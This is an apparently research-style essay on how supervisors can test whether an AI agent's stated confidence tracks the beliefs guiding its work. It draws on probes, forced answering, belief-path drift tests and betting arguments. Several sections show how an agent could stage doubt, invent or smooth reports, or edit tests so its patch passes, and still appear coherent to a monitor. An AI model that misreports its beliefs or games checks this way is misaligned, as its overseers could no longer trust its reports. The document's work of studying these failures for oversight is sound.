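Readout noise can also make a report look insufficient. Suppose a model correctly gives half its patients a 40% chance of illness and the other half 60%, and diagnoses only the second half, but its reports are randomly ten points too high or too low. A report of 50% is then equally likely to come from either half. Among the patients with that report, those the model diagnoses are ill 60% of the time and the rest 40%, so the decision adds information to the report even though the model left nothing out on purpose. Averaging several reports for each patient would reduce this effect.

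Yamin and colleagues also tested a property close to the martingale property. They asked each model for the probability that a patient was ill, the probability of each possible value of a further fact about the patient, and the probability of illness given each value. The average of the conditional probabilities of illness, weighted by the probabilities of the values, should equal the first answer. The models usually missed by much more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one, so a supervisor can't infer from either coherence or agreement with actions that a model has the other.

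### One number behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a way to compare models' stated beliefs with their decisions without knowing the outcomes. They asked each model 16 questions about each case, three about the probability of an event and 13 about what to do. The cases involved kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the others.

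For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models were less consistent, and their decisions depended on the wording of the prompt. For example, describing the action as a bet often raised the level of belief at which they acted.

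Answers can agree because they all depend on the facts of the case, so agreement alone does not show that they come from one belief. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder held the case fixed. They had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, begin reasoning about it five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each beginning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the beginnings. Reports and decisions also generally predicted each other better when they followed the same beginning.

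A supervisor should take both readings from copies that share the agent's reasoning so far. A fresh copy may reason its way to a different belief, and the mismatch would then look like confabulation.

### Reading an answer before the model gives it

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word in the text it processes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose, using the activations from its reasoning so far.

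They compared the probes with two other methods. In forced answering, they cut the reasoning short, told the model to answer immediately, and read off its probability for each option. In the second method, they gave another language model, the monitor, only the written reasoning and used it to identify which answer, if any, that reasoning had reached.

The two main models were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, probes and forced answers revealed the final choice near the start, well before the monitor could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that take several steps to solve, DeepSeek-R1's final choice was hard to predict at first by any method, and all three methods improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by how differently probe and monitor accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. For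 DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two tests was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

They call reasoning performative if the model keeps writing as though undecided after it has become confident of its answer. They also concluded that visible changes of mind, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probes show large shifts in belief. Their counts support a weaker claim, that these changes are less than half as common when the model seems settled. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to recall questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. These responses still had 0.020 visible changes of mind per step, compared with 0.045 in the others.

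They also did not reliably happen near a shift in the probe's reading. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts within ten steps and found patterns that varied with the model, the dataset and the size of the window. A supervisor who compared the two paths step by step would therefore find many mismatches even in genuine reasoning.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made three smaller models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The models usually moved most of the way to their final answer in a single sentence. Gemma 4 typically reached that point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. The timing depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, which Boppana and colleagues had emphasised.

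After that sentence, the models often went on hedging and rechecking, with little effect on the probability of the final answer. But GPT-OSS 20B was still using what it had written, since it changed its answer 28% of the time when Scalena and colleagues altered half the numbers in this later text. They call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it does not influence the answer, which is too strong.

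### When a probe reads the next word

A model that weighs several options in writing has to name them, and its activations must encode each name just before the model writes it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested whether an answer probe might be detecting these upcoming names rather than a decision.

Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and kept the runs that ended correctly. From each run, they took the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on these activations. One predicted the candidate the model was about to name and was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. The other predicted the final answer and was right only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. Llama 3.1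 8B gave similar results. In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced the activations at one such point with those from just before the model named a different candidate. This made the model name that candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%.

Their other main experiment supports Boppana and colleagues. It used Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a probe that could read all the preceding reasoning. In one layer, the final-answer probe beat a simple baseline by 63 percentage points, and the next-option probe beat its baseline by 23. The final-answer probe was 40 points above its baseline even before the model had mentioned any option. Because the model, task, probe and positions all differed between the two experiments, it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

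A probe meant to measure a model's belief would hide performative reasoning if it instead picked up the option the model was about to mention. In performative reasoning, the model writes as if undecided after it has settled on an answer. The probe's reading would change with each rejected option the model discussed, which would seem to confirm the doubt in the text. Anyone who uses a probe as a second source of evidence about belief should first check how well it predicts the next option mentioned.

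### Updates that weaken over a long game

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared models' stated beliefs, activations and actions in games with hidden information. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B played a repeated game with two actions, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game about a secret word and a hidden player. Before each move, the model stated its estimate of the hidden fact, such as the opponent's strategy, and a probe estimated the same fact from the model's activations.

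The probe was more accurate than the model's statement in four of five comparisons. But Sobotka and colleagues trained their probes on the true value of the hidden fact, so a probe can pick up information in the activations that the model doesn't use. When they altered the activations in the direction that the probe reads, play in the repeated game moved towards the expected strategy in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The information therefore has a small influence on the model's actions.

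In about 95% of the repeated games, the best action given the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. The models also made poor use of the beliefs they stated, partly because they preferred whichever action was labeled "A", even when the other would have earned more. An observer who inferred beliefs from these actions would mistake that preference for a belief about the opponent.

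Sobotka and colleagues also compared each change in belief, measured in log-odds, with the change that Bayes' rule required. For beliefs read by a probe, the correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the repeated game and by the third turn in the other two games. Llama's updates in the repeated game were about the right size at first but later became too small.

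The probe's design might make the updates smaller on average, whereas random error in the probe would lower the correlation without having that effect. If the model tracks the proportion of times the opponent has played each action, the tenth action changes that proportion much less than the second does. A probe with fixed weights would then show shrinking updates, although Bayes' rule gives equal weight to both actions. The probe's design can't be the whole explanation, because the stated beliefs also became less coherent over time.

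Unlike this comparison, the excess-movement test doesn't require knowing how strong the evidence is, but it would need many observations to detect very weak updates. Suppose an agent has a correct belief of 0.8, receives a signal that is right 75% of the time, and changes its log-odds by only a tenth of the proper amount. Normalised excess movement is about 0.1, far below the coherent value of 1. But each update produces an average movement of only 0.0003, so it would take about 10,000 such updates to reach the minimum total movement of 3 that Augenblick and Rabin recommend.

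### What staged doubt looks like to the tests

An agent might settle on "yes" or "no", equally often, before it writes anything. Its inner belief in "yes" then stays at 0.95 or 0.05, but it reports 0.5 at first and then feigns some doubt. The table shows three ways it might do this after settling on "yes". After settling on "no", it reports 1 minus each reported belief in the table.

| Stated path | Stated movement | Normalised excess movement | Inner movement |
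|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.57, 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0 |

The first performance has too little movement, because a coherent reasoner who reaches 0.7 sometimes turns out to be wrong. The third has too many reversals. The second has almost exactly the right amount of movement and passes. A test for reversals would catch an agent that repeated the second performance on every task, but an agent that varied its performance could pass that test too.

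A supervisor can detect all three from the inner path. To do so, the supervisor can multiply each stated change by the inner change over the same stretch, add up the products, and divide by the total stated movement. The result is 1 if the paths move together and 0 if all the doubt is staged. The stretches should be long because visible changes of mind and probe shifts coincided only loosely in time.

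Readout noise also makes an agent's stated belief change when its internal belief has not. Questioning two copies that share the agent's written reasoning would distinguish this noise from staged doubt, because only staged doubt would change both copies' answers in the same way.

An honest agent can also fail this comparison, because the probes of Boppana and colleagues predict which option the model will choose, not how likely that option is to be right. A student in an exam might give option B a 60% chance of being right, then 80%, then 65%, and intend to pick B the whole time. A probe that predicts the student's choice would stay near 100% throughout. Some of DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations in high-confidence responses may likewise have been real changes in confidence that didn't change its choice. A probe trained to predict whether the chosen answer is correct would avoid this problem,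 but training it requires questions with known answers.

*Stories in Space* (2026) trained probes to predict the probabilities that a model's outputs expressed at each point in a story. A probe trained this way learns to reproduce the model's stated answers, including any confabulation, so it cannot independently check them.

### No drift tests on probe-read paths yet

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an excess-movement or drift test on belief paths read by a probe. *From Drift to Coherence* comes closest, but it tests a model's output probabilities for repeated answers, not a path read from activations.

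Such a test might reveal less about the model than one would expect. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines a path by stopping a model at various points in its reasoning, sampling many continuations from each, and counting how often each final answer occurs. If the model generates the continuations the same way as the original reasoning, this path automatically has the martingale property, as does a model's probability for one fixed answer later in a list. A model that reasons badly will therefore also pass the test.

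An ideal probe for the final answer would estimate the same probability from the reasoning so far, so it would also pass the test. Drift in a real probe's readings would therefore be a sign of a poor probe, not an incoherent model. Sampling also adds noise. With ten continuations at each point and a true probability of 0.5, this noise adds 0.05 to the average excess movement at each step. After five steps it has added 0.25, which equals the total movement expected of a coherent path starting at 0.5.

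Forced answers are more promising because they show what answer the model would give if it had to stop now. This need not equal the average of what it would output later, so a drift test could find a real fault. The data from Scalena and colleagues are unsuitable for this test because they include only responses in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. Even a coherent model would show a strong upward drift in that sample.

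## Predictable belief change in agents that compute or forget

The belief-path tests assume a reasoner that never loses evidence and has already worked out everything its evidence implies. Agents on long tasks meet neither condition. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, so the software that runs an agent often deletes or summarises early material to make room. An agent also needs time to work out what its evidence implies, and its beliefs change as it does so. In either case, the direction of the change may be predictable even if the agent has made no mistake.

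### Trusting one's future beliefs

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, under which a person's present belief should match the belief they expect to have later. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives its exact form:

P(A, given that my later belief in A will be r) = r.

Someone who learns only that they will give A a probability of 0.8 tomorrow should give it 0.8 today. If they follow this rule for every probability, their beliefs have the martingale property, meaning that their present belief equals the average of their possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely they now think each one is.

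Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates Reflection will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. Suppose a coding agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will be 90% confident by evening that its patch is correct. It suspects it gets overconfident, so it gives the patch only a 70% chance of being correct if that happens.

In the morning, a bookmaker buys a ticket from the agent for $0.70. The ticket pays $1 if the patch is correct, and the sale is cancelled unless the agent's evening belief is 0.9. The bookmaker also bets the agent $0.10 at even odds that the evening belief will not be 0.9. If the evening belief is 0.9, the bookmaker sells the agent a $1 ticket on the patch for $0.90. The agent considers each bet fair at the time. The table shows the bookmaker's profit.

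| Outcome | Ticket bought | Side bet | Ticket sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening belief 0.9, patch correct | +$0.30 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | +$0.10 |
| Evening belief 0.9, patch faulty | −$0.70 | −$0.10 | +$0.90 | +$0.10 |
| Any other evening belief | $0 | +$0.10 | none | +$0.10 |

The agent loses ten cents whatever happens. Yet its only fault in the morning is suspecting it will be overconfident later, which seems sensible if it has been overconfident before.

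Critics of Reflection have described many such cases, which Briggs sorts into six types. In David Christensen's example, someone is about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection requires them to be 99% sure already. In William Talbott's example, someone eating spaghetti knows that they will later forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti 10% of the time. Reflection requires them to be only 10% sure now that they are eating spaghetti.

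Frank Arntzenius gives an example in which a person's belief can change predictably without any forgetting. Monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks will replace the traveller's memories with memories of the mountains. A traveller on the mountain path is certain of the route, but on arrival can't rule out that the monks planted the memories, even though they are accurate. The traveller's belief in having come by the mountains therefore falls to 1/2. An agent that knows someone sometimes rewrites its notes may likewise have to doubt a note that nobody has changed.

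Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of the critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens, and answered them without relying on betting arguments. Briggs keeps the principle but restricts it to people who are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence. Everyone else should use

P(A, given that my later belief in A will be r) = r − D,

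where D is the amount by which they expect r to exceed what the evidence supports. The coding agent's D is 0.2. In Briggs's view, its sure loss reveals self-doubt, which is less serious than incoherence.

The corrected rule follows from the definition of D, so it cannot serve as a test by itself. A supervisor who wanted to allow for forgetting would need a separate estimate of how much the agent forgets.

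### An agent that loses its evidence

Suppose an agent is investigating a crash and gives the database a 0.5 chance of being the cause. It then reads a log that justifies a belief of 0.9. Later, the software deletes the log to free up space, and the agent's belief returns to 0.5. The drop's movement is 0.4², or 0.16. Uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so uncertainty reduction is −0.16 and excess movement is 0.32. Yet each of the three beliefs was right for the evidence the agent had at the time.

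If the log had pointed away from the database, the belief would have gone to 0.1 and back, again with an excess of 0.32. When both kinds of log are equally common, the rises and falls balance, so a test for simple drift detects nothing, but the excess-movement test detects a large excess. If the answer eventually becomes known, average movement is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.57, compared with a starting uncertainty of 0.25, so normalised excess movement is 2.28. An agent that repeatedly found and lost the log would exceed the single-path cutoff of 2.69 in its ninth round.

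The calibrated person described earlier who reports only the latest signal is an extreme case, equivalent to an agent whose context holds one observation. With signals that are right three times in four, two successive signals disagree 37.5% of the time, and each disagreement changes the belief by 0.5. Movement, which is the squared change, therefore averages about 0.094 per report. Total movement reaches Augenblick and Rabin's minimum of 3 after about 32 reports, which gives the test enough data to flag this person. Yet nobody who remembered only one signal could do better. On a belief path, this forgetting looks the same as base-rate neglect, in which a reasoner still has its earlier evidence but gives it too little weight.

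A supervisor would want to know about either problem, since an agent that has lost the log may repeat work or fix the wrong component. But an agent that loses evidence needs more storage or better notes, while one that neglects evidence needs to reason differently. To tell which problem an agent has, the supervisor can give the deleted text to a copy of the agent and ask again. If the copy reports 0.9, the deletion explains the drop.

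The supervisor can also skip the steps where the software deleted something and test the stretches in between. Within each stretch the agent only gains evidence, so a coherent agent's excess movement still averages zero.

This doesn't work for tests that combine readings from before and after a deletion. Suppose the agent finds the log again and its belief rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A supervisor who remembers the first reading could have predicted the rise, but the agent could not. The noise-corrected statistic of Akke and colleagues uses the previous belief in place of the present one. For the readings 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, it gives 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.32, which would count as entrenchment. All the readings in such a statistic must come from the same stretch.

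Summaries can instead lead an agent to count the same evidence twice. The software might replace the log with a note that the database is 90% likely to be at fault, without recording why. If the agent then reads the log again and treats it as new evidence, it multiplies its odds by 9 a second time, from 9 to 81. Its belief rises to 0.988, with an excess movement of −0.07. An agent can therefore move too little when it keeps a conclusion but forgets the source, whereas an agent that loses its evidence moves too much. The supervisor's record should include each deleted passage and whatever replaced it.

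### Changing one's mind by thinking

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical uncertainty, such as how an unseen coin landed, from logical uncertainty, which thought alone can resolve, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. An agent that has a whole program in its context and must say whether the program will crash on a given input faces logical uncertainty, because it has all the evidence but has not done the computation.

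Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. If the digit is a 7, that follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. A coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of a conclusion as of whatever implies it, so it must already be certain of the digit. The betting argument is just as strict, since a bookmaker can secure a sure profit by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.

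Garrabrant and colleagues propose to limit the bookmaker's computing power. Each day, the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every claim, and a ticket on a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true. A theorem prover slowly works out which claims are true. Traders, which are computer programs, take the bookmaker's role by buying and selling tickets at the posted prices. They must run in polynomial time, meaning that their computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be one.

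This requirement restores much of what the belief-path tests look for. A logical inductor's belief in any one claim must eventually settle. If it kept swinging substantially forever, a trader could make unlimited money by buying tickets at low prices and selling them at high ones. The martingale property also returns in the long run. Over a long series of similar questions, the gap between a logical inductor's current expectation and its prediction of its later expectation shrinks to zero, so it stops giving low estimates when it predicts that its later estimates will be high.

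The guarantee is weaker than the one for a Bayesian reasoner because it applies only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how long convergence takes are poor and that their algorithm is impractical. A logical inductor may also lose a finite amount of money, so its beliefs could drift predictably on its first thousand questions, and it can have biases that no efficient program could find. Someone who has already run the program knows which way the agent's belief will move, but this is not a fault in the agent, just as it is not a fault to be ignorant of a coin toss that someone else has seen.

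A supervisor therefore can't rely on the 5% false-alarm rate of a single-path cutoff when some of the movement comes from thinking. But a persistent, simple bias is still a fault. If an agent's confidence rises by 0.05 whenever it thinks, on question after question, a very simple trading strategy can exploit it forever. The supervisor's bets on drift or on a return towards 0.5 are strategies of this kind. The entrenchment that He and colleagues reported in models reasoning without new data would be such a bias, if their readings were accurate, because the starting belief alone predicted the drift.

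A logical inductor can correct its biases because it has a record of which of its earlier claims the theorem prover confirmed. A language model that starts every task with the same weights and an empty context has no such record, so it can repeat the same bias indefinitely. A supervisor could give the agent its belief paths from earlier tasks, along with the answers, and test whether the bias shrinks.

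### When the evidence is ambiguous

Kevin Dorst and other philosophers have argued that even a rational reasoner's beliefs can drift predictably if the reasoner is unsure what its own beliefs are. This could happen when ambiguous evidence makes it hard to tell how confident to be.

*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) uses the example of a person who will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, but whose belief in heads will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Their present belief in heads is 0.5, but their average later belief is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An agent that reviews code for a security flaw might be in a similar position if a flaw is unmistakable once seen but safe code leaves only vague impressions.

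In the model, a person who sees tails has a belief of 0.5 in heads and also thinks there is a 50% chance that they are certain of heads. This is strange but mathematically consistent. Because the person doesn't know that they are not certain of heads, they can't infer from their uncertainty that the coin landed tails. That inference would take their belief in heads to 0 and restore the average to 0.5.

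The excess-movement test cannot detect this drift. Once the answer is known, the path is 0.5, 1, 1 after heads and 0.5, 0.5, 0 after tails. Both paths have a movement of exactly 0.25, which equals the starting uncertainty. A bet that the belief will rise does detect the drift. With a stake of 1, the supervisor's wealth grows by half whenever the coin lands heads and otherwise stays the same, so it passes 20 after eight heads, which takes about 16 tasks on average.

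Whether the drift is irrational depends on what the bookmaker is allowed to do. Suppose the person posts a price for heads each day, and the bookmaker buys one ticket today for $0.50. If tomorrow's price is $1, the coin landed heads and the ticket pays $1, for a profit of $0.50. If tomorrow's price is still $0.50, the coin landed tails, and the bookmaker makes the same profit by selling the person two worthless tickets at $0.50 each.

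The person can avoid this loss by looking at the price they are about to post. If it is $0.50, they can work out that the coin landed tails and lower the price to zero. Zollman and Dorst conclude that in this set-up the person must either lose money or stop violating Reflection as soon as their actions reveal their beliefs. The same choice arises if the bookmaker offers a small test bet and watches whether the person accepts.

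If the bookmaker must instead choose every bet in advance, without reacting to prices or choices, they cannot guarantee a profit. Dorst and other colleagues had earlier proposed this as the fair version of the argument, because the bookmaker has no information that the person lacks. Zollman and Dorst leave open which version is right, but they show that someone who knows their own beliefs and still drifts in this way can be made to lose for certain in all three versions.

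They also warn against obeying Reflection for its own sake. The person could satisfy it by ignoring heads and staying at 0.5 whatever happened, but by the person's own estimate, this would never lead to better decisions and would sometimes lead to worse ones.

Asking an agent for its probability is much like making it post a price. An agent that has just written "0.5" and can see that number in its context could infer that it found no flaw. Ambiguity therefore does little to excuse drift in an agent that keeps reporting its beliefs, provided the reports are reliable. Zollman and Dorst stress this condition because the drift can persist if people's actions follow their beliefs only loosely. A language model's stated probabilities vary between samples and can leave out information that affects its decisions, so ambiguity may still excuse some drift. A supervisor could compare copies that can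 see their own earlier reports with copies that cannot. If ambiguity causes the drift, the copies that can see their reports should drift less.

### Outcomes that depend on the agent

The question can change during a long task. Suppose an agent gives its patch a 0.9 chance of passing the test suite, then lowers its estimate to 0.6 after the user adds three harder tests. This step has an excess movement of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, but the two estimates are about different test suites. The supervisor can avoid this problem by always asking about the original test suite.

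Another weakness of asking whether the agent will succeed is that the answer depends partly on what the agent does. The test can still be valid, because a coherent agent takes its own likely actions into account and its belief in success can still have the martingale property. Problems arise when the agent can choose the outcome to suit its reports, or when the reports themselves affect the outcome.

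Suppose a supervisor asks an agent how likely it is to submit its patch before midnight. The agent can pass the coherence tests with reports unrelated to its work, like the earlier agent that moved its stated belief at random. If its reports end at 0.6, it can also make them calibrated by drawing a random number and submitting the patch with probability 0.6. Similarly, an agent that says its patch will pass the software tests, and then edits those tests so that it does, can appear coherent and accurate.

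An agent's reports affect the outcome if the supervisor acts on them. Suppose the supervisor sends help whenever the agent reports at least a 20% chance of failure, and the agent always succeeds with help and always fails without it. If the agent reports 10%, no help will come, so it should expect to fail. If it then raises its report to 90%, help will come, so it should expect to succeed. An agent that keeps switching between these two reports adds 0.64 to its movement each time, although each correction is a sensible response to the previous report.

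Garrabrant and colleagues studied claims of this kind, which are true only if the reasoner gives them a probability below some threshold on a certain day. Over a long series of such claims, a logical inductor's probabilities approach the threshold, until no efficient trader can tell which side of it they will fall on. The agent in the example would settle at almost exactly 20%. Its probability would then be steady, but it would reflect the supervisor's rule for sending help, and the supervisor could learn nothing from it about the difficulty of the task. The supervisor would learn more by asking about something that neither of them can change, such as whether the bug was in a particular file when the task began.

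## Which false reports the tests catch and which they miss

An agent that forgets or is still computing can fail a belief-path test without misreporting anything, and an agent that misreports its beliefs can pass. A report is false here if it differs from the belief that guides the agent's work, whether or not the agent means to mislead. How much data a test needs to detect false reports depends on how the agent produces them. The agent may make up a new number each time, consistently shift its numbers in one direction, smooth its reported path once it has the answer, or report a coherent path unrelated to its evidence.

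### Numbers invented afresh

Suppose an agent has no view on whether its patch is correct and answers every request with a random number between 0.3 and 0.7. These numbers have a variance of 0.4²/12, or 0.0133. The squared difference between two independent draws averages twice that, so each new report adds about 0.027 of movement. Uncertainty doesn't fall on average, so all of this movement is excess, and the path passes the single-path cutoff of 2.69 after about 100 reports. A supervisor who bets on a return to 0.5 with a stake of 1 − 2p would typically need about 116 reports to reach a wealth of 20, or about 27 with stakes five times as large.

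The range of the invented numbers matters because movement grows with its square. If the agent picks numbers between 0.45 and 0.55, movement per report is a sixteenth as large, and the path needs about 1,600 reports to pass the cutoff. The drift test misses both versions because the rises and falls balance.

Correcting for readout noise hides this fault. Invented numbers are statistically identical to readings of a constant belief with a large random error, so the noise-corrected excess movement averages zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest treating very large random error as "a deviation to be detected rather than a nuisance to remove". A supervisor who applies the correction should also check how much noise it removed, which here would have a standard deviation of 0.115. Invented numbers from two copies of the agent with the same context would also be unrelated at every step, whereas reports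 of a real belief would tend to rise and fall together as evidence arrived.

### Numbers pushed to one side

Now suppose the agent has a coherent belief whose changes have a standard deviation of 0.05, but it adds 0.01 to every change it reports. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% false-alarm rate, the drift test needs about

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.05 / 0.01)² = 196 independent changes.

These changes can't all come from one task, because the added amounts would total almost 2 and a probability can rise by at most 1. They could come from 20 tasks with ten changes each, and the agent would then overstate its belief by 0.1 at the end of each task. A push half as large would take four times as many changes to detect.

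Whether the excess-movement test detects the push depends on where the beliefs lie. If they are all close to 0.8, the multiplier 2p − 1 is nearly constant, so the test is about as sensitive as the drift test. If they are spread evenly around 0.5, the effects above and below 0.5 cancel.

An agent that adds 0.1 to every report from the start passes both tests. Its reports change by the same amounts as its belief, so the changes still average zero. The tests can detect an exaggeration that grows, but a constant one can be detected only once the answer is known and the reports turn out to have been 0.1 too high on average.

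### Paths smoothed after the fact

An agent that writes its log at the end of a task knows how the task turned out. It might record its confidence as 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, although its real belief swung widely. The recorded movement is 5 × 0.1², or 0.05, compared with the 0.25 expected of a coherent path that starts at 0.5 and ends at 0 or 1.

One such path proves nothing, because a coherent reasoner can also have a smooth run. For N independent paths, the expected total movement is 0.25N and the variance is at most 0.3125N. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a coherent agent's total is as low as 0.05N is at most

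0.3125N / (0.2N)² = 7.8/N.

This falls below 5% only with 157 paths. The Z test needs 60, because it requires a total movement of at least 3 and each path adds very little.

Betting on momentum is much faster. After the first change in each path, the supervisor bets that each change will go in the same direction as the one before, with a stake of size 1. The four remaining changes multiply the wealth by 1.1⁴, or about 1.46, so the wealth passes 20 at the end of the eighth path. The supervisor can place these bets on a finished log by reading it one line at a time.

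An agent that reports as it works can't smooth its reported beliefs towards an answer it doesn't yet know, but it can report bad news in stages. If its belief drops from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, it can report 0.7 first and 0.6 later. Economic forecasters may do the same.

Hedge funds provide evidence because some of their reports later turned out to be fraudulent. A fund reports its gain or loss to investors every month, and its manager often has discretion over how to value the assets. A manager who reports only part of a loss at first and the rest later creates momentum in the fund's returns. But momentum can also arise innocently when assets rarely trade, because the manager has to value them from old prices and the reported value catches up gradually.

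Bollen and Pool (2008), in *Conditional Return Smoothing in the Hedge Fund Industry*, tried to separate these explanations by looking for managers who report gains in full but delay losses, since old prices should delay both. They found that this one-sided pattern was related to the size and volatility of investors' cash flows, as one would expect if managers feared withdrawals, and that it was a leading indicator of fraud. Bollen and Pool (2012), in *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, found that funds charged with legal or regulatory violations showed warning signs in their returns more often than other funds.

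A supervisor can use the general equation for Bayesian beliefs to run the same comparison on an agent. The multiplier f is the previous change if it was a fall, and zero if it was a rise. A positive average product means that falls tend to continue. If falls continue but rises don't, the agent is probably not just slow to absorb evidence. It may be delaying bad news, or it may find bad news harder to interpret.

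### Coherent but false

In the earlier example of the patch, an agent with a belief of 0.6 runs a test and moves to 0.82 after a pass or 0.18 after a failure. Suppose another agent never runs the test and instead picks its report at random, giving 0.82 with probability 66% and 0.18 with probability 34%. Its reports have the same distribution as the honest agent's. A coherence test based only on the reports will therefore flag both agents equally often, however many tasks the supervisor collects.

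No choice of multiplier could solve this problem, because any sequence of reports with the martingale property could have come from a coherent reasoner. Suppose the last report is q and the claim is true with probability q. A reasoner who knew how the sequence was generated, and had no other evidence, would then hold the reported beliefs at every step.

If the agents may be wrong about their signals, we can learn even less from their beliefs. In an example from Molavi, applied here to the claim that a patch is correct, every agent starts at 0.5. A quarter of them move to 0.8 and the rest become certain, so every belief rises and the average is 0.95. The joint probabilities in the table would make this consistent with Bayes' rule, even though it looks like an obvious failure.

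| Signal | Probability with patch correct | Probability with patch faulty | Belief after signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.8 |
| Conclusive | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0.4375 | 0 |

The agents expected to find a fatal flaw almost 44% of the time but never found one. They applied Bayes' rule correctly to a very inaccurate model of their evidence.

Molavi proves that some mistaken model of the evidence can explain any such pattern. The theorem covers one update by many identical agents with independent signals, and it assumes an observer who sees the whole distribution of their beliefs without error. These assumptions make a non-Bayesian easier to catch, so relaxing them would not give the observer a stronger test. The most important assumption makes a non-Bayesian harder to catch, because the observer places no limits on what the agents may believe about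 their signals and doesn't ask them. Molavi discusses a stricter rule from Shmaya and Yariv, under which agents may misjudge how often signals occur but may not expect signals that never occur. That rule would exclude the example, because it would require some beliefs to fall.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes another way to restrict the excuses, in which Bohren and Hauser also observe agents' forecasts of their own later beliefs. An agent that expected a 44% chance of finding a fatal flaw would have to say so in advance. A supervisor could then compare that forecast with how often the agent finds one.

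### Why outcomes are not always enough

Comparing reports with outcomes would catch the agent that never ran its test. If about 60% of such patches are correct, then only about 60% of the patches it gives a 0.82 chance of being correct will turn out to be so. But economists have proved that this comparison does not catch every forecaster who knows nothing.

A forecaster who knows only that it rains on half of all days can report 50% every day and be calibrated. This fails if the frequency of rain changes, but *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) recounts Foster and Vohra's result that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can still produce calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does. The forecaster does this by choosing forecasts partly at random.

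Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result to any test that compares forecasts with outcomes and is unlikely to reject the true probabilities. The proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. A forecaster who knew how the outcomes would be generated could report the true probabilities and would be likely to pass. By a minimax theorem, the order of play does not matter when both sides can randomise, so the forecaster also has a random strategy that is likely to pass without knowing anything about how the outcomes are generated.

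This result concerns what such tests can guarantee, and doesn't show that an agent would find the strategy or be able to compute it. It also covers only tests that must accept a true forecast of any process. A supervisor usually knows something about the process, but that knowledge may not help enough. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that if the order of outcomes is known to carry no information, there is a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass, but it requires unlimited data.

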